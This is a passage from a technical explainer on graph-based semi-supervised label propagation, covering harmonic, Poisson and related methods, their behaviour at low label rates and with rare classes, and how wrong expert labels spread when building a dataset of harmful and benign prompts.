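In a test on 2,200 images of handwritten 1s and 2s, 92 of them labelled, this correction raised accuracy from 94.70% to 97.25%. Zhu and colleagues estimated q from the labelled images, which they had drawn at random. A team that deliberately looks for harmful seeds, as it may have to when harm is rare, would overestimate q if it used those seeds, so it needs a separate random sample for the estimate.

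A score near 0.5 can mean that nearby seeds disagree or that all the seeds are far away. A probability model based on the energy can distinguish these cases. Zhu and colleagues assign each set of scores a probability proportional to exp(−βE(f)), where β is a positive constant, so lower-energy sets are more likely. The harmonic solution is both the most probable set of scores and the average one. Each score's variance is proportional to the item's diagonal entry in (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹.

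In the equal-weight chain, the variance at u2 is a third larger than at u1 or u3, which are closer to a seed. *Mathematical Foundations of Graph-Based Bayesian Semi-Supervised Learning* shows a similar pattern for a related model, with lower uncertainty near the ten labelled points in an artificial set of 200. But in the harmonic model the variance doesn't depend on what the labels are. An item between two seeds has the same variance whether their labels agree or not, so a low variance doesn't show that a label is safe to use.

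### The first experiments on text

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on posts from online discussion groups, using three pairs of topics:

| Task | Posts in each class |
|---|---|
| PC hardware or Mac hardware | 982 and 961 |
| Microsoft Windows or Mac hardware | 958 and 961 |
| Baseball or hockey | 994 and 999 |

They represented each post by its word counts, giving more weight to rarer words, and joined each post to its ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity c. The edge weight was exp(−(1 − c)/0.03), so a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 counts 28 times as much as one with a similarity of 0.8. For embeddings of length 1, this is the Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of about 0.24.

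For each number of labelled posts, up to 100, the researchers drew ten random sets of seeds and averaged the accuracy on the remaining posts. They compared the method with copying the label of the nearest labelled post and with the voted perceptron, a classifier trained only on the labelled posts. Harmonic propagation was much more accurate than both. The paper plots these results as curves, without accuracy figures. Class mass normalisation helped less here than with the images.

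The thesis prints figures for a close relative of the method. Zhu trained support vector machines, standard classifiers that learn a boundary between two classes, using a measure of similarity computed from the graph Laplacian. The table compares their accuracy with the best result from three ordinary similarity measures, averaged over 30 random sets of labelled posts:

| Task | Labelled posts | With the graph | Best without the graph |
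|---|---|---|---|
| Baseball or hockey | 10 | 63.1% | 68.1% |
| | 50 | 96.7% | 84.1% |
| | 90 | 97.0% | 89.3% |
| PC or Mac hardware | 10 | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| | 50 | 81.1% | 77.6% |
| | 90 | 86.3% | 82.5% |
| Religion or atheism | 10 | 55.2% | 61.2% |
| | 50 | 80.4% | 70.7% |
| | 90 | 84.5% | 77.7% |

The graph improved accuracy on all three tasks with 50 labelled posts but reduced it on all three with ten. Harmonic propagation also has trouble at very low label rates.

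These tasks also suited a graph unusually well. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the method did well because people in a discussion quote one another, which links posts on the same topic even when the first and last posts in a thread share few words. The thesis lists the five nearest neighbours of one post about computer monitors. Three quoted that post or were quoted by it, a fourth quoted the same source, and the fifth had the same author's signature. Adversarial prompts may instead share text because people have used the same template for both harmful and harmless requests. Success on newsgroup topics is therefore weak evidence that the method can separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

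### Letting the seeds' scores move

Clamping makes sense if the expert labels are correct. In *Learning with Local and Global Consistency* (2004), Zhou, Bousquet and colleagues present a variant that lets the seeds' scores change too. Local consistency is the same as the smoothness assumption. Global consistency means that items in the same larger cluster are likely to share a label, even if they are far apart.

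The method gives each item one number per class, here one for harmful and one for benign. Let Y be the table of starting values, in which each seed has a 1 for its expert label and all other entries are 0. Let S be the table of edge weights after dividing each w_ij by √(d_i d_j), which reduces the influence of items with many heavy edges. Each round computes

F(t+1) = αS F(t) + (1 − α)Y

where α is a number between 0 and 1. An item thus combines what it receives from its neighbours with its own starting values, and a larger α gives the neighbours more influence. The rounds converge to

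F* = (1 − α)(I − αS)⁻¹ Y

where I is the identity matrix. Each item then takes the label with the larger number. The two numbers need not add up to 1, so neither is directly comparable to a harm score.

The same F* minimises a cost with two parts:

Q(F) = ½ [Σ w_ij ‖F_i/√d_i − F_j/√d_j‖² + μ Σ ‖F_i − Y_i‖²], with α = 1/(1 + μ)

The first sum penalises differences across edges, much as the energy does. The second penalises departures from the starting values. It includes the unlabelled items, whose starting values are 0, and so pulls their numbers towards 0. Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.99 in all their experiments, which makes μ about 0.01, so the penalty for moving the seeds away from their starting values is small.

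Suppose that three seeds are joined by edges of equal weight, and that experts labelled two of them harmful and one benign. With α = 0.99, the benign seed ends with 0.66 for harmful and 0.34 for benign, so its neighbours' labels outweigh the expert's. This happens for any α above two thirds, whereas clamping would keep the seed at benign. The change helps if the expert's label was a mistake, but if the item only looks harmful and the expert correctly recognised it as benign, the method discards a correct label.

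A simpler way to loosen the clamping keeps the averaging rule. Zhu and colleagues suggest attaching an extra node to each doubtful seed and moving the expert label to that node. If the new edge has weight c, the seed's own score becomes

f_i = (c y_i + Σ_j w_ij f_j) / (c + d_i)

A seed with a benign label, a degree of 5, and neighbours that all score 1 has a score of 0.5 if c is 5 and 0.1 if c is 45. As c grows, the solution approaches the clamped one. Bengio and colleagues derive the same rule from an objective that balances fit to the expert labels against the energy.

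They also add a small penalty that pulls every score towards zero, so the scores have a unique solution even in pieces of the graph without a seed. They write the two labels as −1 and +1, so zero means undecided. On a harm scale from 0 to 1, the same penalty would mark every seedless piece as benign, so it would need to pull towards 0.5 instead.

Neither variant is clearly more accurate. Zhou and colleagues compared their variant with harmonic propagation on 3,970 newsgroup posts about cars, motorcycles, baseball and hockey, using 4 to 50 labelled posts and running 100 trials at each size. The harmonic method, with class mass normalisation, was very good with four labelled posts, worse with ten, and somewhat better than their variant with larger numbers.

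They attribute the dip to the estimated class shares. The four classes were nearly equal in size and every sample had at least one post from each, so samples of four labelled posts gave almost exactly the right shares, but samples of ten often did not. On 3,874 images of digits, the new method had fewer errors. Each method in these comparisons used its best settings, except for α, and a team with only a few labels would have no reliable way to find those settings.

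### Computing the scores for a large dataset

Inverting the matrix directly takes on the order of n³ operations for n unlabelled items. For a million items, that is about 10¹⁸ operations, and the inverse alone would fill eight terabytes. In Zhu's tests, direct inversion took about 7 seconds for 1,427 items and about 2,000 seconds for 7,797.

Repeated averaging avoids computing the inverse and uses only the edges that exist. With a million items and at most 15 million edges, one round takes at most 30 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. But the method can take many rounds. In a chain with 100 unlabelled items between two seeds, making the error ten times smaller takes about 4,800 rounds. Bengio and colleagues put the total computation for a graph with n items and k neighbours per item at no more than about kn². The Gauss–Seidel method is slightly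 faster because it uses each new score as soon as it is available instead of waiting for the next round.

Conjugate gradient is a standard solver for large sparse systems of this kind. Each step takes about as much computation as a round of averaging, but the solver chooses its steps so that later ones don't undo the progress of earlier ones. Without rounding errors, it needs at most 100 steps for the chain of 100 items. Dividing each equation by the item's degree first, a technique called Jacobi preconditioning, often reduces the number of steps further.

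Zhu compared these methods on eight datasets. Repeated averaging approached the exact scores very slowly. Conjugate gradient with preconditioning was often among the fastest to get close, but on some datasets it failed to converge. This may be because Zhu used a Matlab function for a variant, conjugate gradient squared, which lacks the ordinary method's guarantee of convergence for these equations.

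The labels usually settled long before the scores did, because a score only has to reach the correct side of 0.5. But on the religion and atheism posts, only about 80% of the labels matched the exact solution. That is a reason to check that the equations hold to within a small error before using the labels, especially for items with scores close to 0.5.

Another way to save time is to group similar items and solve for the groups. On 1,600 images of digits, ten of them labelled, Zhu replaced the 1,590 unlabelled images with about 100 groups and matched the accuracy of the full solution. This shortcut is a problem for safety labels if each item belongs to exactly one group. All the items in a group then receive the same score, so a harmful prompt and a benign lookalike in the same group can never receive different labels.

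## How many expert labels are enough

No fixed number of seeds is enough for harmonic propagation. In *Poisson Learning*, Calder, Cook and colleagues (2020) tested the method, which they call Laplace learning, on 70,000 images of handwritten digits. It was about 95% accurate with 16 labelled images of each digit (0.23% of the collection), but about 16% accurate with one of each, when guessing would give 10%. With one label per digit, the scores had become almost equal across the whole graph, which can also happen to harm scores.

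### Why the scores flatten

Suppose thousands of harmful prompts form one group and thousands of benign prompts form another. The edges inside each group are so strong that all its unlabelled prompts have nearly the same score. Many weak edges, with a total weight of 100, connect the two groups. Experts have labelled one harmful prompt with a degree of 5 and one benign prompt with a degree of 10.

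The correct scores, 1 for the harmful group and 0 for the benign one, have an energy of 100 because they differ across every edge between the groups. A flat score of 1/3 for all the unlabelled prompts has an energy of 3.3, because the scores then change only on the edges around the two seeds, which are clamped at 1 and 0. The harmonic solution is close to the flat one, with 0.355 for the harmful group and 0.323 for the benign group. With a cutoff of 0.5, the method labels every unlabelled prompt benign.

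The random walk gives another way to see this. A walk that starts in the harmful group has to find a single seed among thousands of prompts, and it usually crosses between the groups several times first. By then its position hardly depends on where it started. The number of steps this takes is the walk's mixing time. After that, the walk visits each item in proportion to the item's degree, so its chance of ending at a particular seed is also roughly proportional to degree. Nearly every unlabelled item therefore has a score close to

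c = (total degree of the harmful seeds) / (total degree of all seeds)

which is 5/15 in the example. This number depends on which prompts the experts happened to label. If the harmful seed came from a crowded template and had a degree of 20, c would be 2/3 and the method would label every prompt harmful. The digit test had one set of scores for each digit, and each image took the digit with the highest score. When the scores flattened, most images took the same digit.

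More seeds make it easier for a walk to end in the group where it began. Here are the scores when every harmful seed has a degree of 5 and every benign seed a degree of 10:

| Seeds in each group | Score of harmful group | Score of benign group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | 0.323 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 50 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 500 | 0.962 | 0.019 |

Fifty seeds in each group are enough here, but not if the collection grows. With ten times as many prompts and the same number of edges per prompt, the weight between the groups rises to about 1,000. The same seeds then give scores of 0.43 and 0.29, so the method again labels everything benign.

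Nadler, Srebro and Zhou proved in *Semi-Supervised Learning with the Graph Laplacian* (2009) that this happens in general. They kept the number of seeds fixed and let the number of unlabelled items grow without limit. If the items fill a region of two or more dimensions, the scores approach a constant, with ever narrower spikes at the seeds. This need not happen on a line, because a walk cannot pass a seed without landing on it. Replacing clamping with a penalty for departing from the expert labels doesn't help, since a spike can match the labels while adding almost no energy.

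Their numerical example had 3,000 points in two overlapping groups, with two labelled points in each. The exact solution put 45% of the points on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two labels. Repeated averaging, stopped after 1,000 rounds and before it converged, put only 17.1% on the wrong side. The exact solution was nearly flat, but it also gave sensible labels when the cutoff was well chosen.

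So flat scores can still rank items usefully. In the two-group example, subtracting c leaves the harmful group with a positive score and the benign group with a negative one. Calder and colleagues made the same correction to the digit scores with one labelled image per digit, and accuracy rose from 16% to 85.9%. The spikes already contained useful information, but comparing uncorrected scores between classes had obscured it.

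### What the label-rate theorem means for a real dataset

Calder, Slepčev and Thorpe (2020), in *Rates of Convergence for Laplacian Semi-Supervised Learning with Low Labeling Rates*, let the number of seeds grow with the dataset and asked how fast it must grow. Their graph joins items that lie within a distance of about ε, measured on a scale where the whole collection has a width of about 1. The label rate is β. As the dataset grows and both numbers shrink,

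- the scores approach a constant if β is far below ε²
- the scores approach a sensible limit, which agrees with the expert labels, if β is far above ε².

The comparison with ε² comes from how far a walk gets from its start. If a fraction β of the items are seeds, a walk takes roughly 1/β steps to reach one. Each step has a length of about ε, but the steps go in random directions, so after 1/β steps the walk is about ε/√β from its start. When this distance is small, the walk ends at a nearby seed, whose label is likely to be relevant. With ε = 0.1 and β = 4%, the distance is 0.5, which is half the width of the collection. With β = 0.25%, it is 2, so the walk can move across the whole collection before it reaches a seed.

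A team can't calculate the required number of labels from ε², because the theorem describes a limit and leaves its constants unspecified. A label rate of twice ε² might be ample or far too low. The theorem also assumes a connected region with no empty gaps, seeds drawn at random, and correct labels that vary smoothly, and a collection of prompts doesn't closely match these assumptions. Harm labels jump from 0 to 1, sometimes between prompts that are almost identical. Gaps between groups can make the task easier than the theorem suggests, because they keep a walk near its starting point.

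The theorem is more useful as a warning that higher dimensions can require many more labels. A graph of this kind is connected only if ε is larger than about (ln n / n)^(1/d) for n items in d dimensions. For a million items in two dimensions, this threshold is about 0.004, and a label rate of ε² would mean about 14 seeds. In ten dimensions, the threshold is about 0.33, and the same formula would give about 107,000 seeds. These seed counts ignore the unknown constants, so they are not targets. But text embeddings have hundreds of coordinates, and even if prompts vary in far fewer directions, results from two-dimensional examples are likely to be too optimistic.

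Checking a finite dataset directly is easier. If nearly all the harm scores lie in a narrow band around c, there are too few seeds for a cutoff of 0.5. A team can also set aside a random sample of expert labels, propagate from more and more of the remaining labels, and see when accuracy on the sample stops improving. The sample must contain enough harmful items to estimate how often the method misses them.

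### Poisson learning

Calder and colleagues designed Poisson learning for very low label rates. It gives each item a number u, and it doesn't clamp the seeds. Let y be a seed's expert label, 1 or 0, and let ȳ be the fraction of seeds that are harmful. The method solves

Σ_j w_ij (u_i − u_j) = y_i − ȳ if item i is a seed, and 0 if it is not

with the condition Σ d_i u_i = 0, which picks out one solution. In the electrical circuit, this means feeding current in at the harmful seeds and drawing it out at the benign ones instead of fixing their voltages. With one harmful seed and nine benign ones, the harmful seed supplies 0.9 units of current and each benign seed removes 0.1, so the total is zero.

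In the random-walk version, walkers carry labels from the seeds, and each item records the labels of the walkers that reach it. After the mixing time, these walkers carry an uninformative average of all the labels, and subtracting ȳ cancels that average. The remaining score comes from the early steps, when walkers are still near their seeds. In the two-group example with one seed per group, the harmful group gets a positive score and the benign group a negative one, so a cutoff of zero labels both correctly.

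The researchers compared the methods on digits, clothing images (FashionMNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10), each with ten classes. They averaged accuracy over 100 random draws of the seeds:

| Dataset and method | 1 label per class | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, harmonic | 16.1% | 28.2% | 42.0% | 57.8% | 69.5% |
| Digits, Poisson | 90.2% | 93.6% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
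| Clothing, harmonic | 18.4% | 32.5% | 44.0% | 52.2% | 57.9% |
| Clothing, Poisson | 60.8% | 66.1% | 69.6% | 71.2% | 72.4% |
| Objects, harmonic | 10.4% | 11.0% | 11.6% | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| Objects, Poisson | 40.7% | 46.5% | 49.9% | 52.3% | 53.8% |

With one label per class, even copying the label of the nearest seed in the graph beat harmonic propagation on all three datasets. Copying was 55.8% accurate on the digits.

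Poisson learning can be less accurate than harmonic propagation when labels are plentiful. *Robust Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Learning via p-Conductances* (Robertson, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on Cora, a network of research papers linked by citations. With one label per class, Poisson learning was 57.4% accurate and harmonic propagation 21.8%. With 100 labels per class, harmonic propagation was more accurate, at 81.8% against 76.0%.

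Their own method first spreads each seed's label a short distance through the graph. It then minimises the energy while fixing only the difference between the average scores of the two sets of labels, so any individual seed's label can change. It reached 58.9% on Cora with one label per class. With two classes and no initial spreading, the method would rank items exactly as Poisson learning does, which may be why the gain is small.

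A better embedding also reduces the damage. David and Weinshall (2026), in *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model*, compared the methods on photographs in 100 classes, using embeddings learned without labels. They added their own method, VAST, in which each item collects evidence for every class from nearby seeds and then from its neighbours, until one class has at least 75% of the total. Stopping there prevents later rounds from averaging away a clear early result. VAST then trains a classifier on the labels it has inferred.

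| Method | 1 label per class | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the seeds alone | 29.4% | 38.8% | 47.6% |
| Nearest seed | 31.0% | 37.4% | 43.4% |
| Harmonic propagation | 29.4% | 40.2% | 47.7% |
| Poisson learning | 38.6% | 45.1% | 50.1% |
| VAST | 39.2% | 47.8% | 54.4% |

With a stronger embedding model, DINOv2, and one label per class, harmonic propagation no longer collapsed. Its accuracy was 57.1%, slightly less than the 58.4% of a nearest-seed classifier, which ignores the unlabelled images. Poisson learning reached 69.8% and VAST 70.1%, so the choice between those two mattered much less than the choice of embedding.

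These experiments used images or citation networks, and the image tests gave every class the same number of seeds. The results are good evidence that Poisson learning works with few labels, but weak evidence of how it would perform on a collection in which 1% of the prompts are harmful.

### When harmful items are rare

Random seeds contain few harmful items when harm is rare. If 1% of a collection is harmful, 100 random seeds include one harmful item on average, and there is a 37% chance that they include none. Without any harmful seeds, every harm score is 0, whatever the graph looks like.

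The problem is worse for individual kinds of harm. A kind that makes up 0.1% of the collection has a 37% chance of being absent from 1,000 random seeds, and a 95% chance of including at least one example takes about 3,000 seeds. If there are ten such kinds, 1,000 random seeds will miss three or four of them on average. Seeds from other kinds of harm may not help, since a request for help with fraud can be far from one for help with a weapon.

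A team can deliberately search for harmful seeds, but this changes the flat score c. With 50 harmful and 50 benign seeds of similar degree, c is about 0.5, even if only 1% of the collection is harmful. Small differences in score then determine whether an item falls above or below the cutoff, and the method may flag much of the benign material.

Class mass normalisation moves the cutoff to suit an estimate q of the harmful share. Rearranged to show the cutoff, its rule labels item i harmful if

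f_i / (1 − f_i) > [(1 − q) / q] × [f̄ / (1 − f̄)]

where f̄ is the average score of the unlabelled items. Take four items with scores of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so that f̄ is 0.225:

| Rule | Cutoff | Items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 0.5 | none |
| Class mass normalisation, q = 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.4 and 0.3 |
| Class mass normalisation, q = 0.25 | 0.466 | none |

With an assumed share q of one in four, the rule should flag one item, but it flags none. It adjusts the total scores of the two classes to match q, which doesn't guarantee that the number of flagged items will match. For these scores, any q from about 0.31 to 0.40 would flag exactly one item.

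This matters most when seeds are few and harm is rare. If every score f_i is close to f̄ and q is well below 0.5, the rule flags almost nothing, even though the ranking of the scores may still be useful.

The alternative is to rank the items and flag the top share q, which would include the item with a score of 0.4 in the example. Zhu and colleagues found this less accurate than class mass normalisation in their digit experiments, because their estimates of q were inexact. A small share is even harder to estimate. If 1% of items are harmful, a random sample of 500 contains about five of them, but could easily contain two or nine by chance. When missing a harmful item would have serious consequences, it is safer to flag more than the estimated share and have experts review the extra items.

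Poisson learning has its own adjustment for unequal classes, which multiplies each class's scores by its true share of the data divided by its share of the seeds. With only two classes, this has no effect because the score for "benign" is always the negative of the score for "harmful", and multiplying each by a positive factor never changes which is larger. The adjustment can make a difference if the team treats each kind of harm as a separate class. With a single harmful class, the team has to move the cutoff away from zero instead.

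### Choosing which items experts label next

Experts can start with a few seeds and let the current scores guide which items they label next. Zhu, Lafferty and Ghahramani proposed a way to do this in 2003, which picks the item whose label should most reduce the expected number of errors. If a harm score is the probability that an item is harmful, then the chance of mislabelling it at a cutoff of 0.5 is the smaller of f_i and 1 − f_i. The expected number of errors is

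R = Σ min(f_i, 1 − f_i)

To evaluate a candidate k, the algorithm works out what R would be if the expert called it harmful and what it would be if the expert called it benign. It weights these two results by the current probabilities, f_k and 1 − f_k:

expected error after labelling k = f_k R(k harmful) + (1 − f_k) R(k benign)

The expert then labels the candidate with the lowest expected error, and the algorithm repeats the calculation with the new seed.

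Choosing the item whose label would most reduce the expected number of errors can select a different item from the simpler rule of choosing the score closest to 0.5. Suppose one isolated prompt has a score of 0.5, and 100 nearly identical prompts each have a score of 0.4. Labelling the isolated prompt reduces the expected number of errors by only 0.5. Labelling one of the 100 also determines the labels of nearly all the others, which reduces the expected number of errors by about 40.

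The algorithm doesn't need to solve the whole problem again for each possible answer. Let G be the matrix (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹. If the expert gives item k the label y_k, the new score of item i is

f_i + (y_k − f_k) G_ik / G_kk

In the equal-weight chain A–u1–u2–u3–B, labelling u2 harmful raises u1's score from 0.75 to 1 and u3's from 0.25 to 0.5. When a collection is too large for the full matrix G to fit in memory, a team can evaluate a shortlist of candidates by solving one set of linear equations for each.

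The main weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the current scores are accurate. Suppose ten prompts contain a kind of harm that no seed covers, and their nearest seeds are benign lookalikes. If each has a score of 0.02, together they contribute only 0.2 expected errors, although the true number is ten. The algorithm will therefore send the experts almost anything else first. The calculation is also unreliable while the scores are nearly the same for every item, because they then depend more on the degrees of the seeds than on the items themselves.

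Experts should therefore spend part of their time on items that the scores would not select. Labelling at least one item from every cluster of embeddings can uncover a kind of harm that forms its own cluster, even a small one. It will often miss harm that shares a cluster with benign prompts, so experts should also spend some of this time on pairs of items with close embeddings but conflicting labels.

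## How a wrong expert label spreads

The rule for choosing which items experts label next treats every expert label as correct, and clamping then holds that label fixed. If the label is wrong, the error can reach every unlabelled item connected to the mislabelled seed. The equations for the harmonic solution give the exact change in each item's score.

### Influence weights and reach

In short form, the harmonic solution is

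f_U = H y_L, where H = (D_UU − W_UU)⁻¹ W_UL

The entry H_ij is the influence weight of seed j on item i. It is the share of the item's harm score that comes from seed j, and also the chance that a random walk from the item ends at that seed. If each connected part of the graph contains a seed, every walk ends at one, so each row of H sums to 1.

Item i's score is the sum of H_ij y_j over all seeds. Changing seed j's label from benign to harmful therefore raises the score by H_ij, and the opposite change lowers it by the same amount. If several labels are wrong, their effects add up.

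The sum of column j of H is the seed's reach, the total amount by which the unlabelled scores move if its label changes. The reaches of all seeds sum to the number of unlabelled items, so at a label rate of 1% the average reach is 99. A team can find every seed's reach without computing H by solving (D_UU − W_UU) t = 1 once, where 1 is a vector of ones, and then summing w_ij t_i over each seed's unlabelled neighbours.

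### A chain with a third seed

Take the equal-weight chain A–u1–u2–u3–B, in which A is harmful and B is benign, and join a third seed, C, to u2 with an edge of weight 1. The influence weights are:

| Seed | u1 | u2 | u3 | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 1 |
| B | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |

The expert's answer for C gives these scores:

| Label of C | u1 | u2 | u3 |
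|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1) | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Benign (0) | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

All three scores change, but with a cutoff of 0.5 only u2's label changes. An item's label changes only if the seed's influence weight exceeds the distance from the item's score to the cutoff. When C changes from harmful to benign, u1's score starts 0.375 above the cutoff and falls by 0.25, so u1 is still labeled harmful.

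Reach therefore doesn't measure how many labels are wrong. A seed with a reach of 50 might move 50 items from one end of the scale to the other, or move 50,000 items by 0.001 each. Such small shifts usually change few labels, but they can change many when there are so few seeds that the scores are nearly equal. If nearly every score in a large collection is 0.5005 and the threshold is 0.5, lowering them all by 0.001 changes the label of nearly all of the collection from harmful to benign.

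### Which seeds do the most damage

Hubs have a large reach because many walks pass through them. When the scores are flat, a seed's influence is roughly proportional to its degree. If 99 seeds have a degree of 10 and one has a degree of 50, the hub supplies about 4.8% of every unlabelled score, five times as much as any other seed. With 100,000 unlabelled items, its reach is about 4,800. If the hub's label is wrong, most of the damage is spread thinly, and other seeds can often outweigh it.

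A wrong expert label does more damage when its seed is the only one in its region. Suppose 500 prompts about one kind of fraud have strong edges to one another and only a few weak edges to the rest of the collection. If experts have labelled only one of them, nearly every walk from the other 499 ends at that seed. Its influence weights are therefore close to 1, and a wrong label on it reverses almost all of the other 499 labels. The scores will still be close to 0 or 1, so nothing about them suggests a mistake.

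Dense groups of copies also spread a wrong label. If 200 prompts come from one template and each has edges to its 15 nearest neighbours, most of those edges stay inside the group. A single seed then determines the label of the whole group. If that seed is mislabelled, any classifier trained on the results gets 200 wrong examples.

The rule that Zhu and colleagues proposed for choosing seeds tends to pick the items whose labels would determine the most others, which are also the items where a mistake would spread furthest. In their calculation, the ratio G_ik/G_kk is the influence weight that item k would have on item i if experts labelled k. Someone who deliberately corrupted a few high-reach seeds could do the same damage as these mistakes.

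### How often experts are wrong or disagree

The MetaHarm videos give some idea of how often expert labels are doubtful. Most of the 19,422 videos had a label from only one expert, but Jo and Wojcieszak had more than two experts label 2,225 of them and measured the agreement. The experts agreed 88% of the time on whether a video was harmful. When they assigned the six categories of harm, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.76. Percentage agreement ranged from 87% for addictive harms, such as gambling videos, to 59% for hate and harassment.

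Chance could account for much of the 88% agreement, because the experts marked about 82% of videos as harmful. If the overlapping sample had the same share, two people guessing in those proportions would agree about 71% of the time. The chance adjustment used earlier for edge agreement would reduce 0.88 to about 0.59.

Agreement between experts also gives only a rough idea of their error rate. If two experts made mistakes independently and equally often, 88% agreement would mean that each was wrong about 6% of the time. But experts who share a misunderstanding will agree on the same wrong label, so the true rate could be higher. Some disagreements may have no right answer under the written policy, which is likely to matter more for harassment than for gambling. Clamping those seeds at 0 or 1 hides the doubt about their labels.

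Existing datasets can have higher error rates. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) used language models to look for wrong labels and estimated error rates of 6% to 21% in the datasets it examined. Not all of these were safety datasets, so the range is only a rough guide to the error rate in a team's own seeds.

### Independent mistakes and shared ones

If mistakes are independent, propagation can average many of them away. Suppose each seed's label is wrong with probability p. Item i's average score then becomes

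0.5 + (1 − 2p)(f_i − 0.5)

where f_i is the score it would have with correct labels. Errors pull the average towards 0.5 but leave it on the correct side as long as p is below one half. The variance around that average is p(1 − p) Σ_j H_ij², which is small when an item's score draws on many seeds and largest when it draws on one.

If an item's score comes equally from 20 harmful seeds, each with a 10% chance of a wrong label, the score falls to 0.5 or below only when at least ten of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of that is about 1 in 140,000. If the same misunderstanding would make all 20 labels wrong together, the score has a 10% chance of falling to 0. The average score is 0.9 in both cases.

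Safety labels are prone to correlated errors. An annotator who doesn't know what a financial "haircut" is will probably mislabel every request that depends on the term, and an embedding is likely to place those requests close together. The mislabelled seeds then surround the same unlabelled items and reinforce each other's errors.

Experiments that flip labels at random leave this problem out. In one such test on photographs of objects, Robertson and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels, and their method was 3.8% more accurate than Poisson learning. Their method's initial spreading step blurs isolated mistakes. Clamped propagation cannot use this step because it computes scores only for unlabelled items, and after the step every item carries some label information.

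Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) found in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* that human annotators' errors were harder to detect than artificial ones. A method that copes well with randomly flipped labels may therefore do worse on the mistakes of a real labelling team.

### What the published bounds guarantee

Several published results limit the effect of wrong labels, but each depends on conditions that a collection of prompts may not meet. For the version of their method closest to Poisson learning, Robertson and colleagues give the bound

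change in scores ≤ (size of the label errors) / λ

Both sizes are the square root of a sum of squares, and λ is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. λ is small when only weak edges connect two parts of the graph. It is 0.38 for the original five-item chain with equal weights, but 0.077 when the edge between u2 and u3 has a weight of 0.1, so weakening that one edge makes the bound five times looser. The bound covers only the total change and doesn't identify which items would change label.

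Cortes, Mohri and colleagues (2009), in *Stability Analysis and Learning Bounds for Transductive Regression Algorithms*, studied how far any score can move when one seed is swapped for another item. They considered versions of the harmonic method and of local and global consistency that let the seeds' scores differ from their labels. For both, they argue that the largest change need not shrink as the number of seeds grows. For local and global consistency, they construct an example in which the change is always at least ½ × C/(C + 1), where C is the weight on fitting the labels. But the score that moves this much belongs to the newly labelled item, so the example doesn't show that one wrong label must spread widely.

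They prove a better guarantee for a method that forces all the scores to sum to zero, on a connected graph with labels of limited size. With labels of −1 and +1, m seeds and s = mλ/C − 1, no score can move by more than

√2/s + √(2m)/s²

when s is positive. For 1,000 seeds and C = 1, this is 0.019 if λ is 0.1, but 0.71 if λ is 0.01. A group of 200 copies whose edges to the rest of a large collection have a total weight of 2 is enough to push λ down to about 0.01. The guarantee is therefore weak for a graph that contains the kind of isolated group where a wrong seed is most damaging.

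Other results assume that label errors are random. *Mathematical Foundations of Graph-Based Bayesian Semi-Supervised Learning* describes conditions under which the estimated scores approach the correct ones even with noisy labels. The labels must be drawn independently, the true score must vary smoothly, and the items must lie near a low-dimensional surface. Experts who share a misunderstanding violate the first condition, and near-duplicates with opposite labels are hard to reconcile with the second.

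### Weakening a seed's influence

Soft clamping puts the expert label on an extra node, which reduces the effect of a wrong label. In the three-seed example, joining C to its label with an edge of weight 1 lowers C's influence on u2 from 0.5 to 0.33. u2 then scores 0.67 or 0.33, depending on C's label. A wrong label still puts u2 on the wrong side of the threshold, but by a smaller margin.

Soft clamping helps most when other seeds are nearby to correct the mistake, and does little for a lone seed. Suppose the edge to the expert label has a weight of 1, and the edges leading out of the seed's region have a total weight of 0.1. If the edges inside the region are strong, the label still supplies at least 1/1.1, or about 91%, of every score there. Soft clamping also weakens correct labels as much as wrong ones, unless the team uses heavier edges for the seeds it has checked more carefully.

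A sink node limits influence in a different way. Kveton, Valko and colleagues (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Learning with Max-Margin Graph Cuts*, add a node that every unlabelled item can reach through an edge of weight γ. At each step, a walk from item i ends at the sink with probability γ/(d_i + γ), so distant seeds lose more influence than close ones. They use labels of −1 and +1 and give the sink the value 0. On the harm scale the sink's score is 0.5, and the regularised harmonic solution is

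f_U = ½ + (D_UU − W_UU + γI)⁻¹ W_UL (y_L − ½)

With γ = 1, the influence of C in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.3 at u2, and from 0.25 to 0.1 at u1 and u3. Its reach is halved:

| Label of C | u1 | u2 | u3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (1) | 0.717 | 0.65 | 0.383 |
| Benign (0) | 0.617 | 0.35 | 0.283 |

At a cutoff of 0.5, the labels are the same as before. The sink helps only if the team also sets aside scores near the middle. If the team accepts labels only for scores above 0.7 or below 0.3, an error at C no longer gives u2 a usable label, because 0.65 and 0.35 both fall between those cutoffs. But the team also loses u2's label when C is correct.

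The sink affects isolated items most. With γ = 0.1, a walk from an item with a degree of 10 has a 1% chance of ending at the sink on its first step, but for an item with a degree of 0.01 the chance is 91%. This caution is sensible for an item that resembles nothing else, but it also makes unusual kinds of harm look undecided. Experts need to review such items, since discarding them would remove rare harms from the dataset.

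Kveton and colleagues also bound the error of a version with both a sink and soft constraints, assuming randomly chosen seeds. For the bound to tighten usefully as seeds are added, γ must grow at least as fast as the number of seeds to the power 1.5. Ignoring the unknown constant, 100 seeds would require a γ of about 1,000. At that value, 99% of walks from an item with a degree of 10 would go straight to the sink, so the graph would contribute almost nothing. Kveton and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is not practical for choosing γ and recommend using a validation set, which for a safety dataset means more expert labels.

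### Asking more than one expert

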